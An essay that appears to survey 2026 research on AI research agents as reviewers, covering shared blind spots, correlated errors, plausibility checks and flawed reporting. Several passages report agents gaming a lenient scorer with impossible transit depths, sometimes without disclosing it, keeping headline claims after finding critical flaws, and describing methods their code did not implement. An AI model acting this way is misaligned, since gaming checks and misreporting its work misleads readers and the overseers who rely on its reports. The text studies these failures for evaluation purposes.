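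This comparison is weak evidence. Song excluded one run because its text may not have been the model's unedited output, and could not verify the remaining same-model records. The reviewers also had different information, since only those in the same conversation could see the original request. The errors were planted afterwards, so the reviewers were not looking for mistakes the model had made while writing. Khullar and colleagues found that raters are much less lenient toward work they did not produce, so Song's result does not contradict theirs.

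*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) shows that reviewers can miss many bugs even in code they didn't write. In its benchmark, review agents, some running Claude Opus 5, looked for known bugs in proposed changes. They opened the faulty file in 95.6% of runs and reported some problem with it in 80.2%, but found the actual bug in only 56.2%. They rarely ran the code.

Some of the agents trusted what the author had written about the code. In one task, a comment and the description of the change both stated what the code was supposed to do, and every model accepted a condition that did not do it. In another, Opus 5 assumed the faulty line was correct and checked the rest of the file against it. A new conversation hides the author's reasoning from the model, except for the part repeated in comments and descriptions. It does not fill gaps in the model's knowledge, which a second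 copy of the model is likely to share.

How the scaffold introduces the work also matters. In another experiment by Chen and colleagues, Qwen2.5-72B accepted a wrong claim from a memory block 3% of the time. With an added instruction to treat the memory as true and not verify it, the rate rose to 70%. Many scaffolds return an agent's earlier notes as memory, and an instruction to rely on those notes could cancel the benefit of moving the work out of the agent's own turn.

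Once a reviewer has found a fault, the agent that did the work can probably judge the repair. In *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, Guey and Bougault (2026) offered models corrections to drafts that broke an instruction such as "use only capital letters". A program had confirmed that each correction was valid. Models rejected 15.3% of the corrections to their own drafts when asked in the same conversation where they had written the drafts. Other models, seeing the same drafts for the first time, rejected 20.4%. The difference could be due to chance, and the test used only 85 drafts from four mid-range models, so it could have missed a moderate effect.

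For the leaf script, a reviewer in a new conversation would not see the agent celebrate its 95% accuracy. But it might see the comment "hold out a clean test set" above the faulty line and take it as evidence that the set is clean. The scaffold could remove the comments and ask the reviewer to check one claim, that no test photograph has a copy in the training set. It should still supply the user's request and the data, so that the reviewer can count the copies instead of judging the claim by how the code looks.

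## Reviewer agents that share a model with the author

A reviewer in a new conversation can't see the author's reasoning, but it is still the same model looking at the same files. Many research systems formalize this separation by giving the review to a critic, a second agent with its own instructions. How much the critic can catch depends on how it differs from the author.

A reviewer agent can be independent of the author in three ways. It can start without the author's conversation, run on a different model, or use different evidence, for example by running the code instead of reading the paper.

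Suppose the agent that built the leaf classifier treats a rotated photograph as a new one. A reviewer using the same model will probably do the same, even in a fresh context. Another company's model may avoid the mistake, or it may have learned the same mistake from similar training data. A program that measures how closely each test photograph resembles the training photographs will expose the rotated copies regardless of how either model treats them, but someone has to think of running it.

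### What reviewer agents see

ScientistTwo, the Google system that keeps ideas if they beat a baseline, has a critic at nearly every stage. These critics look at quite different things.

| Agent | What it examines | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Result critic | Results of the new method and the baseline | A decision to keep, tune or discard the idea |
| Peer reviewer | The manuscript | A score from 1 to 10 (below 8, the system runs more experiments) |
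| Rebuttal agents | The review and the code | New experiments that answer the criticism |
| Meta-reviewer | The manuscript and the review | A decision to accept the paper or rework the idea |
| Code auditor | The manuscript and the code | A list of mismatches for the writing agent to correct |

The peer reviewer and the meta-reviewer decide whether the paper is finished, and neither opens the code. When Nam and colleagues tested the system without the code auditor, 11 of 49 papers described a method that did not match their code, compared with none when the auditor was included. The auditor runs on Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that wrote the code, so sharing a model did not stop it from finding these mismatches when it could compare the paper with the code.

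The writing agent then changes the paper to fit the code. A paper on the leaf classifier would accurately describe the faulty order of steps, but no agent would have identified it as a fault. Nam and colleagues also reran the code for every paper and reproduced all the reported scores, but the leaf script's scores would also be reproducible despite the fault.

A system that repeatedly revises its work for one reviewer can also end up tailoring the work to that reviewer. One round of review and new experiments raised the average score from ScientistTwo's own peer reviewer from 5.2 to 6.9. The average score from the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which the system had never used, rose from 5.6 to 5.8. After a second round, the score from ScientistTwo's reviewer rose to 7.6, while the Stanford score fell to 5.7.

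In *AppliedScientist*, Vats, Sharma and colleagues (2026) took more care to give the reviewer a fresh context. Their system revises the code, experiments and text of existing papers, most of them rejected by a conference. The reviewer sees only the current manuscript and related literature, not earlier drafts or scores. Over five rounds, papers improved more with this reviewer's criticism than when the author agent received the same self-review prompt each round. The average gain was 1.16 points with the system's own reviewer and 0.65 with the Stanford one.

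Both gains are calculated from the best revision of each paper, which would inflate them even if revision made the scores vary without improving the papers on average. Also, one author agent received new, specific criticism in each round while the other had a standing instruction, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of independence.

In some systems, a reviewer agent's mistaken approval affects later work. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) describes Station, a shared environment where a reviewer agent assesses papers using instructions modelled on a conference workshop's guidelines. Later agents read, cite and build on the papers the reviewer accepts.

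Reviewers can do more if they can order new measurements. *Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins* (Arai, 2026) describes a physics laboratory where agents assess one another's work and can stop or redirect an investigation. In one case, an experiment agreed with the theory, but repeated reference measurements showed that the signal had drifted during data collection. A reviewer who read only a write-up of that experiment would have seen a successful prediction. The agents instead treated the result as inconclusive and changed the protocol without relaxing their acceptance criteria.

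### The arithmetic of shared blind spots

If two reviewers each miss 30% of flaws, and their misses are unrelated, together they will miss 9% of flaws (0.30 × 0.30).

Now suppose both reviewers are copies of one model, and 20% of flaws are invisible to it because of something it does not know or always misreads. It misses each of the other flaws with probability m. To miss 30% overall, it must have 0.20 + 0.80m = 0.30, so m is 0.125. If b is the invisible share, then

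P(all n copies miss a flaw) = b + (1 − b) × m^n

Two copies miss 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.125², or about 21%. No number of copies can bring the figure below 20%.

The results from one and two reviewers could also have a less worrying cause. Perhaps no flaw is invisible, but 42% are hard to catch, and each copy misses a hard flaw 71% of the time and always catches an easy one. The table shows the percentage of flaws that every reviewer misses in each case.

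| Reviewers | Unrelated misses | 20% of flaws invisible | 42% of flaws hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 2 | 9 | 21 | 21 |
| 3 | 3 | 20 | 15 |
| 10 | under 1 | 20 | 1 |

Ten reviews would be worth paying for if the flaws are hard for the model to spot, but reviews after the second would add almost nothing if the flaws are invisible to it. A developer can tell which case applies by running many copies of the reviewer on known flaws and checking whether the number missed stops falling as copies are added. Some errors behave as if they were invisible, such as the software problems that coding agents misread in the same way five times in a row.

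More reviewers also mean more false alarms. If each of five reviewers wrongly objects to 10% of sound papers, and their errors are independent, 41% of sound papers will receive at least one objection (1 − 0.9^5).

*Theorist Toolbox* (2026), a guide to using agents for economic theory, describes two errors that a verifier would miss even when trying to break a claim. One is a flawed lemma accepted by both the proposing and the verifying agent. The other is a simulation that supports the claim only with the random seed the agent used. The simulation is much easier to fix, since anyone can rerun it with other seeds.

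### How often different models make the same mistake

A reviewer model from another company may still share some of the author model's blind spots, because different models often make the same errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. On a leaderboard with 71 models and three wrong options per question, two models that both erred picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and usually nine wrong options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picking.

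After adjusting for accuracy, two models from the same company agreed on their errors only about 2 percentage points more often than two from different companies on the first leaderboard, and 7 points more often on the second. More accurate models also agreed on their errors more often. The regression for the first leaderboard implies that two models, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, would agree about 74% of the time when both were wrong.

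Random picking is a weak baseline, because some wrong options are more tempting than others and people would also choose those more often. Among the most accurate models, some shared "errors" may also be correct answers to questions with a faulty answer key. Even so, the result matters for any reviewer that checks an answer by working it out again. Kim and colleagues show that such a judge approves a wrong answer whenever it makes the same mistake, and so overrates models less accurate than itself.

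*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier research. Part of any such correlation arises because every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction when something unlikely happens. That applies to people as well, so it would explain the gap only if the human studies used more predictable questions.

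In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) measured reviewers looking for flaws, which neither earlier study did. They planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning, and ran twelve reviewer systems on them. For the astrophysics papers, they also compared which errors six of the systems had found. The correlations between pairs of systems ranged from 0.2 to 0.54.

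If two reviewers each miss 30% of flaws and their misses have a correlation of r, the share of flaws missed by both is 9% + 21% × r. Correlations of 0.2 to 0.54 would therefore leave 13% to 20% of flaws undetected. The example with 20% invisible flaws corresponds to a correlation of 0.58, slightly above the highest that Zubeldia and colleagues measured. However, two of their six entries pool models from three companies and count an error as found if any of the three found it, so the results don't cleanly compare copies of one model with different models.

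Their most encouraging result involves two systems that partly share a model. Claude Code, a coding agent, ran Claude Opus 4.7 with long instructions. SKEPTHICAL, the team's own reviewer, uses Opus 4.7 among other models and has separate agents for citations, mathematics and numbers. Of the 45 numerical errors, Claude Code missed 4 and SKEPTHICAL missed 9. They had only one missed error in common, so the correlation between their misses was about 0.04.

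Both systems ran code to check the numbers, but they selected what to check in different ways. SKEPTHICAL extracted statements from the paper and tested them, and the errors it missed were mainly in statements it had not selected. Claude Code chose which scripts to write. Copies of a model can apparently complement each other if their software directs them to check different things. Across all four types of error, the correlation was higher, at 0.27, and neither system caught about 17% of the errors, compared with the 11% expected if their misses were unrelated.

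In the November newsletter *No. 036*, Torres (2026) summarises an account by Yue Shen, whose team entered a protein design competition with coordinator, executor and reviewer agents. According to Shen, the reviewer helped but did not guarantee correct work, because the agents shared assumptions. MoltJournal, a preprint server for AI agents that Torres also describes, draws its review panels from different model families where it can. Ding and colleagues argue that such a panel is only as independent as its members are different, and that a check the author cannot write, such as a measurement on held-out data, gives more independence.

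### Reading the paper and running the code

*A Society of AI Scientists* (Ahmad, Schmidgall and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of review. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) reports that 35 human-run laboratories let 936 agents do research for twelve weeks. People supplied the hardware, budgets and topics, but were not supposed to write code, debug or edit papers. About two-thirds of the agents ran on Claude models. The agents posted 936 studies to a shared server with their code and data. Most were experiments on fairly small language models, so other agents could rerun them.

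In the final week, one laboratory founded a journal, which handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65. Its referees read only the text. They caught the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions. The corrected versions disclosed the limitation, so the objection could still be true of the experiment without being a fault in the paper.

Such an objection is of almost no use to an editor. If half of all drafts are broken, a draft that receives one has a 52% chance (11 out of 21) of being broken, up from 50%. The sample is small, but the reviewer would have to object to broken drafts much more often than to sound ones for the objection to be useful.

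The journal's editor, also an agent, did better by reading code. When the referees stopped working because their API credit had run out, it opened the code of three waiting submissions. Within 15 minutes it had found a gap between the code and the claim in each:

- A program that was supposed to verify answers looked them up in the answer key.
- A prompt gave the model the functions that it was supposed to discover.
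- A script overwrote failed attempts with the correct answer.

Less than two minutes after the editor issued a warning, another agent checked one of its own submitted papers. It found that benchmark answers had leaked into the experiment and withdrew the paper. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant. The agent had the same model and files before the warning, but no reason to check the paper.

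Three submissions are too few to estimate a detection rate. In a larger test, a guest editor turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the deposited data. These tests overturned the paper's main conclusion for 77 of the 156 major criticisms and 24 of the 120 minor ones. The text-only referees were therefore a good source of ideas for tests, but someone had to run the tests to find out which major criticisms overturned the conclusion.

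Maier adds that all 21 text-only judging configurations tested failed a simple sanity check using text with its words scrambled. This failure also affects how to read the study's most favourable result. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) reports that the agents produced rigorous research. In the blinded comparison, the agents' papers scored about two points out of ten higher than human preprints for experimental rigour, but the raters were two Gemini models that read only the text.

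A reviewer that has tools may not use them. When Zubeldia and colleagues gave Claude Code a one-sentence request for a referee report, it read the paper, ran no scripts and found 29% of the planted errors in the astrophysics papers. With long instructions, it wrote and ran 21 scripts across the papers and found 61%. The instructions explain much of that rise, since the same model found 53% with them in a single call without tools.

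Even with the long instructions, Claude Code never downloaded a cited paper, although it could have, and it found 27% of the citation errors. SKEPTHICAL, whose software forces it to retrieve the cited papers, found 47%. This advantage disappeared on the machine-learning papers, probably because the models had already learned more of that literature.

These reviewers had the paper but not the run record. They could recompute a percentage that did not add up, but they could not find copied photographs in a test set. In *Deterministic Integrity Gates for LLM-Assisted Clinical Manuscript Preparation* (2026), a language model reading the prose caught only 1 of 5 defects planted in the code, and 11 of 27 defects overall. Ordinary programs caught all 27 with no false alarms on clean inputs. These programs would do much worse on a kind of defect that nobody had written them to detect.

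*AutoResearchClaw* (2026) applies such a check to every number in a paper. During the experiments, the system stores each result in a registry that the writing agent can read but cannot change. A program later extracts the numbers from the draft and rejects the paper if any number in the abstract or the results has no match in the registry. This stops an agent from inventing a score, but the contaminated 95% from the leaf experiment would pass because the script did produce it.

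Different kinds of checks also work well together. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) examines whether the numbers in agents' papers can be traced to their evidence. Claude Opus 5.5, shown the same evidence as the human annotators, approved 102 numbers, of which 91 were traceable. When an ordinary program also had to approve them, 52 passed, of which 51 were traceable. The program removed 10 of the 11 wrong approvals, but it also rejected 40 of the 91 traceable numbers, which a person would then have to check.

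### Near-perfect detection in other authors' papers

The strongest evidence in favour of AI reviewers comes from economics. A project at the University of Zurich generated 1,000 papers on the effects of government policies between January and April 2026, far too many for people to check. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) therefore introduces CRED, a catalogue of research errors with a benchmark that measures how many of them an automated verifier detects.

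The first reasoning models, eighteen months earlier, had found about 30% of the errors. By February 2026 the best models found five in six, and in July Codex 5.6 Sol found 99%. The lowest cost of finding half of the errors also fell by a factor of about 90 within a year.

*When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, an older benchmark, collected 91 errors from 83 published papers, all serious enough to lead to a correction or a retraction. No model it tested scored above about 21%. Newer models would surely do better, but a high score on CRED can't be used to estimate how much better, because the two benchmarks contain different errors.

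The 99% detection rate applies to papers with a single error, and Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott found that detection falls when a paper contains several. They measured false alarms with an earlier model, Codex 5.5, so the 99% has no matching false-alarm rate. The verifiers' confidence scores were too unreliable for deciding which papers could skip human review. The benchmark covers only the kinds of error in its catalogue.

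The result rules out the pessimistic view that language models lack the knowledge to find serious errors in research. It also shows that a model's blind spot can be much smaller than the 20% in the earlier example, since the best model's is at most about 1% for the errors in CRED.

Even without favouritism, reviewing its own work is harder for a model because the gaps in knowledge that cause its errors also make them harder to notice. A model that knows rotated copies cause leakage will usually avoid the mistake, so the leaf scripts that contain it come disproportionately from models that don't know. The errors in a benchmark don't depend on what the verifier knows, so a verifier could find 99% of them and still miss a large share of the errors its own model tends to make.

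The author's own checks increase the share of remaining errors that a reviewer running the same model will miss. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 errors, 10 of which its model cannot detect, and it fixes 90% of the rest before review. That leaves 99 detectable errors and 10 undetectable ones. A fresh copy of the model that catches every detectable error would then catch 91% of what remains, compared with 99% if the author had fixed nothing. If the author had fixed 99% of the detectable errors, about 10 of each kind would remain, and the copy would catch only half. The work would have fewer errors in that case, but the review would catch about 10 instead of 99.

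An authorship effect would lower these rates further if the agent reviewed its work in the same conversation. Even an agent that receives a correct review may ignore it. Researchers could measure the effect of a shared model by having a verifier review papers by its own model and by other models, then rerunning the code to identify the actual errors. The 1,000 Zurich papers would be a good place to start. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott have already scanned all of them automatically and are now analysing the results.

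## Whether agents question surprising results

Rerunning and auditing every experiment takes a lot of time and compute, so an agent needs a way to choose which results to examine. One way is a plausibility check, in which the agent compares a result with what it expected before the run and treats a large difference in either direction as a possible bug.

If the agent with the leaf classifier had written down that it expected 70% to 80% accuracy, its score of 95% would have been a reason to look for a fault. A score of 40% would have been too, because guessing gives 50% on a test set that is half healthy and half diseased.

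### What a plausibility check needs

An agent has to state what it expects before a run, because once it has seen the result, it can easily find reasons why that result makes sense. Agents don't seem to do this unprompted. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) presents a protocol that makes an agent record how strongly it believes a hypothesis when it proposes it, and again after each piece of evidence. An agent that planned its work without the protocol used 83% of its steps for tests and none to explicitly update a belief.

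The agent also needs to know how much results normally vary. If a classifier's true accuracy is 75%, its score on 360 independent test photographs will typically differ from that by about 2.3 points by chance (the standard deviation, √(0.75 × 0.25 / 360)). A score of 78% could therefore easily be due to chance, but a score of 95% could not. Many leaks add only two or three points, so they will usually pass a plausibility check.

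Records of normal runs can show what is usual. In *Blind to What They Can Fix*, Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026) had agents write programs for recurring tasks, along with checks to raise an alarm when something went wrong. After the researchers changed the environment, the checks missed at least half of the resulting failures in four of five domains. A monitor built from records of normal runs caught most of the failures in three domains. The strongest agent also wrote checks that caught most of the failures once it knew that only these checks would call it back to repair the program, so it was capable of writing better checks than it had at first.

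Finally, the agent needs a cheap test to run when a result looks odd. Several work for many kinds of experiment:

- Shuffle the labels and rerun everything. A score that stays high points to a leak.
- Run a trivial baseline, such as always answering "healthy". If it also scores surprisingly well, the score says little about the classifier.
- Rerun with another seed. A gain that disappears was probably luck, though a bug in the code will usually produce the same gain again. Ding and colleagues list unreported variation between seeds, alongside leakage, as a common reason why good-looking results do not hold up.
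- Count missing outputs and failed calls. This is most useful for surprisingly low scores, because software often counts a missing answer as a wrong one.

### Debugging only the bad results

If an agent looks for bugs mainly when its score falls, this one-sided scrutiny biases its results even if every repair is correct.

Suppose an agent tests 100 ideas that have no effect. A bug adds 5 points to the score in 20 runs and subtracts 5 in another 20. The table shows what the agent reports if it finds and fixes every bug it looks for.

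| What the agent debugs | Reports of +5 | Reports of 0 | Reports of −5 | Average reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 60 | 20 | 0 |
| Only bad results | 20 | 80 | 0 | +1 |
| Good and bad results | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

Debugging only the bad results halves the number of wrong reports, from 40 to 20, but raises the average reported gain from zero to 1 point. Every apparent improvement is caused by a bug. This was also true when the agent debugged nothing, but a reader could then see 20 equally large losses and suspect that the experiments were unreliable. Running more experiments would not help, because the average would converge to 1 point.

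Real debugging misses some bugs. Let p be the share of runs with a bug in each direction, s the size of its effect, b the share of score-lowering bugs that the agent fixes and g the share of score-raising bugs that it fixes. Then

average false gain = p × s × (b − g)

With the numbers above, p × s is 1 point. An agent that fixed 90% of the bugs that lowered its score and 30% of those that raised it would report an average false gain of 0.6 points. If it fixed half of each kind, 20 reports would still be wrong, as many as with perfect one-sided debugging, but the average false gain would be zero. How evenly an agent looks for bugs therefore matters as well as how many it finds. Human researchers have the same problem, and some fields use blind analysis to deal with it, in which researchers finish their checks before they see the result.

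### Experiments with planted results

Few studies directly measure how agents react to implausible results. *InquiTree* (Cui, 2026) comes closest. It turned 30 neuroscience papers into interactive investigations in which an agent proposes studies and receives their results as text. The software sometimes returned a plausible but false result that contradicted the paper, at a rate set by the experimenter. After each result, the agent could repeat the study, explore another question or draw a conclusion. The instructions suggested repeating a study if its result was unexpected or seemed unreliable.

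Cui counted a false result as caught if the agent immediately asked to repeat the study. Many models were right only about half the time when asked directly, outside the investigation, whether each false result was scientifically valid. The share they caught during the investigation could be even lower. Cui concludes that agents lose critical judgement while trying to keep a long investigation coherent.

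Another explanation is that agents need stronger suspicions to request a repeat than to call a statement invalid, because repeating a study takes time. The agents asked for a repeat far more often after false results than after true ones, so a request was some evidence that the result was false. The false results were also designed to be plausible, and the agents had no code or raw data to inspect. An expert who hadn't read the paper might have accepted many of these results too. All five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025.

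In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (2026) tested newer models on real data files. They took 18 questions about gene activity in single cells and edited the files so that the data supported a different answer. The Claude agents followed the edited data in 61% of runs and kept the original answer in 30%. Keeping the original answer could be reasonable if an agent distrusted data that contradicted known biology, but most of these runs never mentioned a conflict.

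The models that could answer more of the questions without data tended to follow the reversed data less often, as the table shows (in percent).

| Model | Score without data | Followed reversed data |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 89 | 52 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 85 | 59 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 81 | 65 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 80 | 63 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74 | 72 |

Five models and 18 questions are too few to establish this pattern, but another test supports it. When Zhang and Li replaced the gene names in ten of the tasks with meaningless codes, the share of runs that followed the reversed data rose from 58% to 93%. The agents could analyse the data, so their knowledge of the genes probably kept them from accepting what it showed.

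This is a problem for plausibility checks, which depend on the same knowledge. An agent that does not know which gene it is looking at cannot notice that the result contradicts the textbooks. The agents did not respond usefully to the contradiction, such as by checking the file or reporting both the expected answer and the one the data supported. But the contradiction did show up when they also had to state whether the data supported their answers. Only 13% of the runs that kept the original answer after a reversal claimed full support, compared with 84% of those that followed the data.

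An agent can also accept a pattern in pure noise without questioning it. Rewolinski and colleagues gave GPT-5.2-Codex 11 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question, and asked for an answer from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes). The agent analysed each dataset 100 times in its original form and 100 times with the values in every column shuffled, which destroys any relationship in the data. It sometimes reported a strong relationship in the shuffled data. In the cases they inspected, it had either misunderstood statistical significance or tried several tests and relied on the most favourable one.

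A few false positives are normal in so many analyses, and the agent did not know the data had been shuffled. Its poor sense of its own reliability is more worrying. A supervising agent read each analysis and estimated how often a repeat would give a more positive answer. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.34 with the true rate on the real data and only 0.18 on the shuffled data. Repeating the analysis was much more informative. Five runs were enough to classify most of the datasets, although the three most ambiguous needed far more.

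The largest study of how agents use evidence, *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026), addresses this question less directly. It examined more than 25,000 runs in eight scientific domains, using GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and gpt-oss-120b. In 68% of the runs analysed for reasoning, the agent obtained a result and carried on without using it. In 26%, the agent revised a belief after evidence contradicted it.

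The 26% is a share of all the runs analysed, including any in which nothing contradicted the agent, so it does not mean that agents ignored three quarters of the contradictions they met. Agents ignored evidence most often in routine workflows (82% of runs), where many results need no response, and least often in tasks that required testing hypotheses (60%). A language model assigned these labels.

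None of these experiments measures one-sided scrutiny. To measure it, researchers would have to plant bugs that raise the score in some runs and lower it by the same amount in others, then count how often the agent investigates each kind.

### Cases from agents' own research

Agents have responded both well and badly to surprising results in their work. In Ahmad and colleagues' study of 936 agents, Maier reports that 20 of the 62 agents in the first laboratory publicly corrected their own claims before publication. They made 32 corrections in total, often within hours of announcing a result. So agents can reconsider a claim they have already made in public, but their detection rate is unknown because nobody knows how many wrong claims the 62 agents made.

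Agents in the same study also plotted thousands of rate-limit errors as a "collapse" of self-improvement. A service returns a rate-limit error when a user sends too many requests, so the error contains no information about whether a model is improving. Counting the failed requests would have revealed the mistake.

An agent that questions only bad results should have debugged the collapse, because it was a bad score, but it was also a striking finding. The study gave negative results the same credit as positive ones, and only 22.6% of its papers reported support for their main hypothesis. Whether an agent questions a result may therefore depend on whether it can publish the result, as well as on whether the number is high. Agents also read too much into less dramatic failures. Of 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, 68% treated this as proof that there was no effect.

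Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, found that agents accepted negative results similarly readily. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. The agents rejected promising hypotheses after testing them on small datasets they had made up or picked by hand, and presented these weak negative results as findings. Both agents spent less than half of their $3,000, so they could have afforded larger tests.

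Other reports describe agents that accept apparent successes without question. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, an account of four research projects run with older models, lists "overexcitement", in which agents declare success despite obvious failures. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes agents that obtain plausible numbers by an invalid method and never question it.

*Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) provides the most detailed observations. It describes a system where agents running Claude Sonnet 5.5 search for better solutions to scientific and engineering problems, and a program scores the solutions. The agents found several faults in the operator's materials. Two reported that a checking program crashed because someone had left placeholders in it. Another noticed that two benchmark files were identical, and one traced invalid numbers to a mistake in the operator's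 mathematical code.

Most of these faults hindered the agents. Their responses to faults that helped them were more mixed. Ganesan describes four cases in which agents exploited an overly lenient scoring program, and in two of them the agents disclosed the loophole in their reports. In one case, agents searching for planets submitted "transits" that were 500% to 1,200% deep. A transit is the dip in a star's light when a planet passes in front of it, so it can't be deeper than 100%. The agents may have known this and submitted the glitches for the points anyway. Ganesan then added physical limits to the scoring program.

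In another run, an agent wrote a scoring rule that gave better solutions lower scores. The task was to sort 31 inputs with as few comparisons as possible. A solution with 186 comparisons scored 1.0, while the record, with 180, scored 0.455. A new record of 179 would have scored only 0.364. Comparing the record's score with the worse solution's would have revealed the fault, but the rule passed every automatic check, including an audit by another agent. The agent writing the final report noticed that the record's score differed from the auditor's figure of 0.545, but did not find out why. The mistake did no harm because no agent found a solution with fewer than 180 comparisons.

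### Surprising results that are real

An agent can apply a strict plausibility check without throwing away important discoveries, which are often surprising, if it runs a follow-up test on each result outside its expected range and rejects only those that fail. If it rejected every result outside that range without testing, it would throw away real discoveries along with the errors.

Suppose 100 results are far better than expected, of which 20 are real and 80 are bugs. Rejecting them all would lose 20 discoveries, and accepting them all would admit 80 errors. A follow-up test that catches 90% of the bugs and wrongly fails 5% of the real results would leave 19 discoveries and 8 errors. Applying a second test to those, with the same error rates but independent mistakes, would leave about 18 discoveries and fewer than one error.

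A test of a surprising result must not reject it just for being large. Retraining on shuffled labels meets this condition, because a leaf classifier that really is 95% accurate will fall to about 50%, just as one with 75% accuracy will. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) recommends asking of any result, even a favourable one, what the evidence would look like if the hypothesis were wrong. Passing such a test makes a surprising result more credible.

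Checking surprisingly bad results as well as surprisingly good ones can also keep an agent from abandoning a good idea when a bug hides a real improvement. The Infinity Machine checks only surprising gains. The software holds a change to the system's own instructions or tools for a person to review if it raises the system's score by more than 0.3, but simply rejects a change that lowers the score by more than 0.03, so a bug that made a good change look bad could go unnoticed.

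One surprising result from the system's search for planets was a star whose light appeared to dip every 5.3 days. Ganesan used two periods of observation to predict when later dips should occur, then looked for them in two periods that had not been used to select the star. The dips appeared, and noise alone would match the prediction that well only about 1 time in 500. A separate reviewing agent also caught a 1,000-day error in the reference date. Two stars eclipsing each other could still explain the signal, so Ganesan reports a planet candidate, not a confirmed planet.

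## Finding a flaw and reporting the result anyway

Three studies from the second half of 2026 followed research agents from a question to a finished paper. In all three, agents often recognised a serious problem in their own work but submitted the paper without fixing it.

A wrong result can reach the reader because of three different failures:

- The agent misses the flaw.
- The agent sees the flaw but doesn't repair it.
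- The agent sees the flaw but leaves its main claim as it was.

In the leaf experiment, an agent that never notices the rotated copies has missed the flaw. An agent that notices them but has no time to split the photographs again can still report honestly by withdrawing the 95% accuracy figure and explaining why. But if it keeps the figure in the abstract and writes under "Limitations" that some test photographs may resemble training photographs, people who read only the abstract won't know that the figure is worthless, even though the agent does.

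Correcting a claim usually takes much less work than finding or repairing a flaw, since it requires only a few sentences. In the earlier example of 100 experiments, 25 were still wrong at the end, and the agent had identified 15 of them. If it withdraws those 15 claims instead of reporting all 25 results as sound, it misleads readers 10 times rather than 25, without any improvement in its checks or repairs.

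### Flaws that agents wrote down and left in place

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* presents AutoResearchEval, a collection of 800 research runs. The tasks were based on 100 published papers from seven scientific fields. Each task described the earlier research and a problem it had left open, but not the paper's method or findings. Eight combinations of model and scaffold attempted every task once, within fixed limits on time and text. They worked through six stages, from planning to writing, and finished by reviewing their own report. Runs averaged 92 steps.

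Experts read complete runs, noted what went wrong and sorted the failures into 45 patterns. A separate judging agent then looked for those patterns in all 800 runs. It had access to the code, logs and data, so it could find contradictions that someone reading only the report would miss.

The most common pattern was "uncorrected self-awareness", in which an agent finds a critical problem while reviewing its own work but reports its conclusion unchanged. The judge found this in 660 of the 800 runs (82.5%). Engineering faults, such as crashes and numerical errors, made up 7.9% of the 12,712 failures the judge recorded.

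The 82.5% is a share of all runs, including any in which the self-review found no critical problem. Among the runs where the review found one, the share that left a critical problem uncorrected must be at least as high. If the labels are right, these agents detected at least one critical problem in most of their runs, so better detection alone would not have fixed their reports.

In one run, the agent had to test whether a simple model could forecast the energy demand of heating and cooling systems better than a deep neural network. It downloaded real data, split them in time order and scaled the inputs using only the training period, which avoided the leaks described earlier. It then compared two generalised additive models (GAMs), which add up a separate curve for each input, with an LSTM, a neural network for sequences. The abstract opens with the result that the smaller GAM's error was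 22.4% lower than the LSTM's.

The LSTM explained only 7.6% of the variation in demand (an R² of 0.076). Always predicting the average would give an R² of about 0, and the agent itself noted that values above 0.6 are typical. Beating this LSTM therefore showed almost nothing about the GAM. If the 22.4% refers to root-mean-square error, the GAM's R² was only about 0.44.

The agent identified this problem in its review section, where it wrote that the baseline was "almost certainly broken" and called the headline finding "uninterpretable". It could have retrained the LSTM or added a comparison it had recommended in the review, with a forecast that repeats the last observed value. That comparison takes one line of code. The agent did neither and left the abstract unchanged.

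Another agent had to estimate physical parameters in six problems and was scored on its average improvement over a reference method. After four attempts, the average was −2.03, mainly because one problem scored −12.1. The agent correctly identified that problem as the main cause and tried once more to improve it, without success. It then turned to an easier problem, where it already beat the reference method, and raised its score there from 0.38 to 0.79, which added 0.07 to the average. Raising the worst score from −12.1 to just −10 would have added 0.35.

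The 82.5% depends on the judging agent's labels. On 50 runs that experts also labelled, 85% of the failures the judging agent reported matched the experts' labels, and it found 81% of the failures the experts had found. These figures are for all 45 patterns combined. The paper treats the group that contains uncorrected self-awareness as less certain, because those labels require judging what the agent under review was thinking, whereas a mismatch between code and report leaves evidence in the files. Even if only 60% of the 660 labels were right, the pattern would still occur in about half the runs.

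The paper classifies the broken baseline under a related pattern, in which the agent does not address contrary evidence. That pattern is not in the less certain group, and the judge found it in 60.8% of runs. In 72.1% of runs, the code did not implement the method the report described.

### Papers that claim unfinished work

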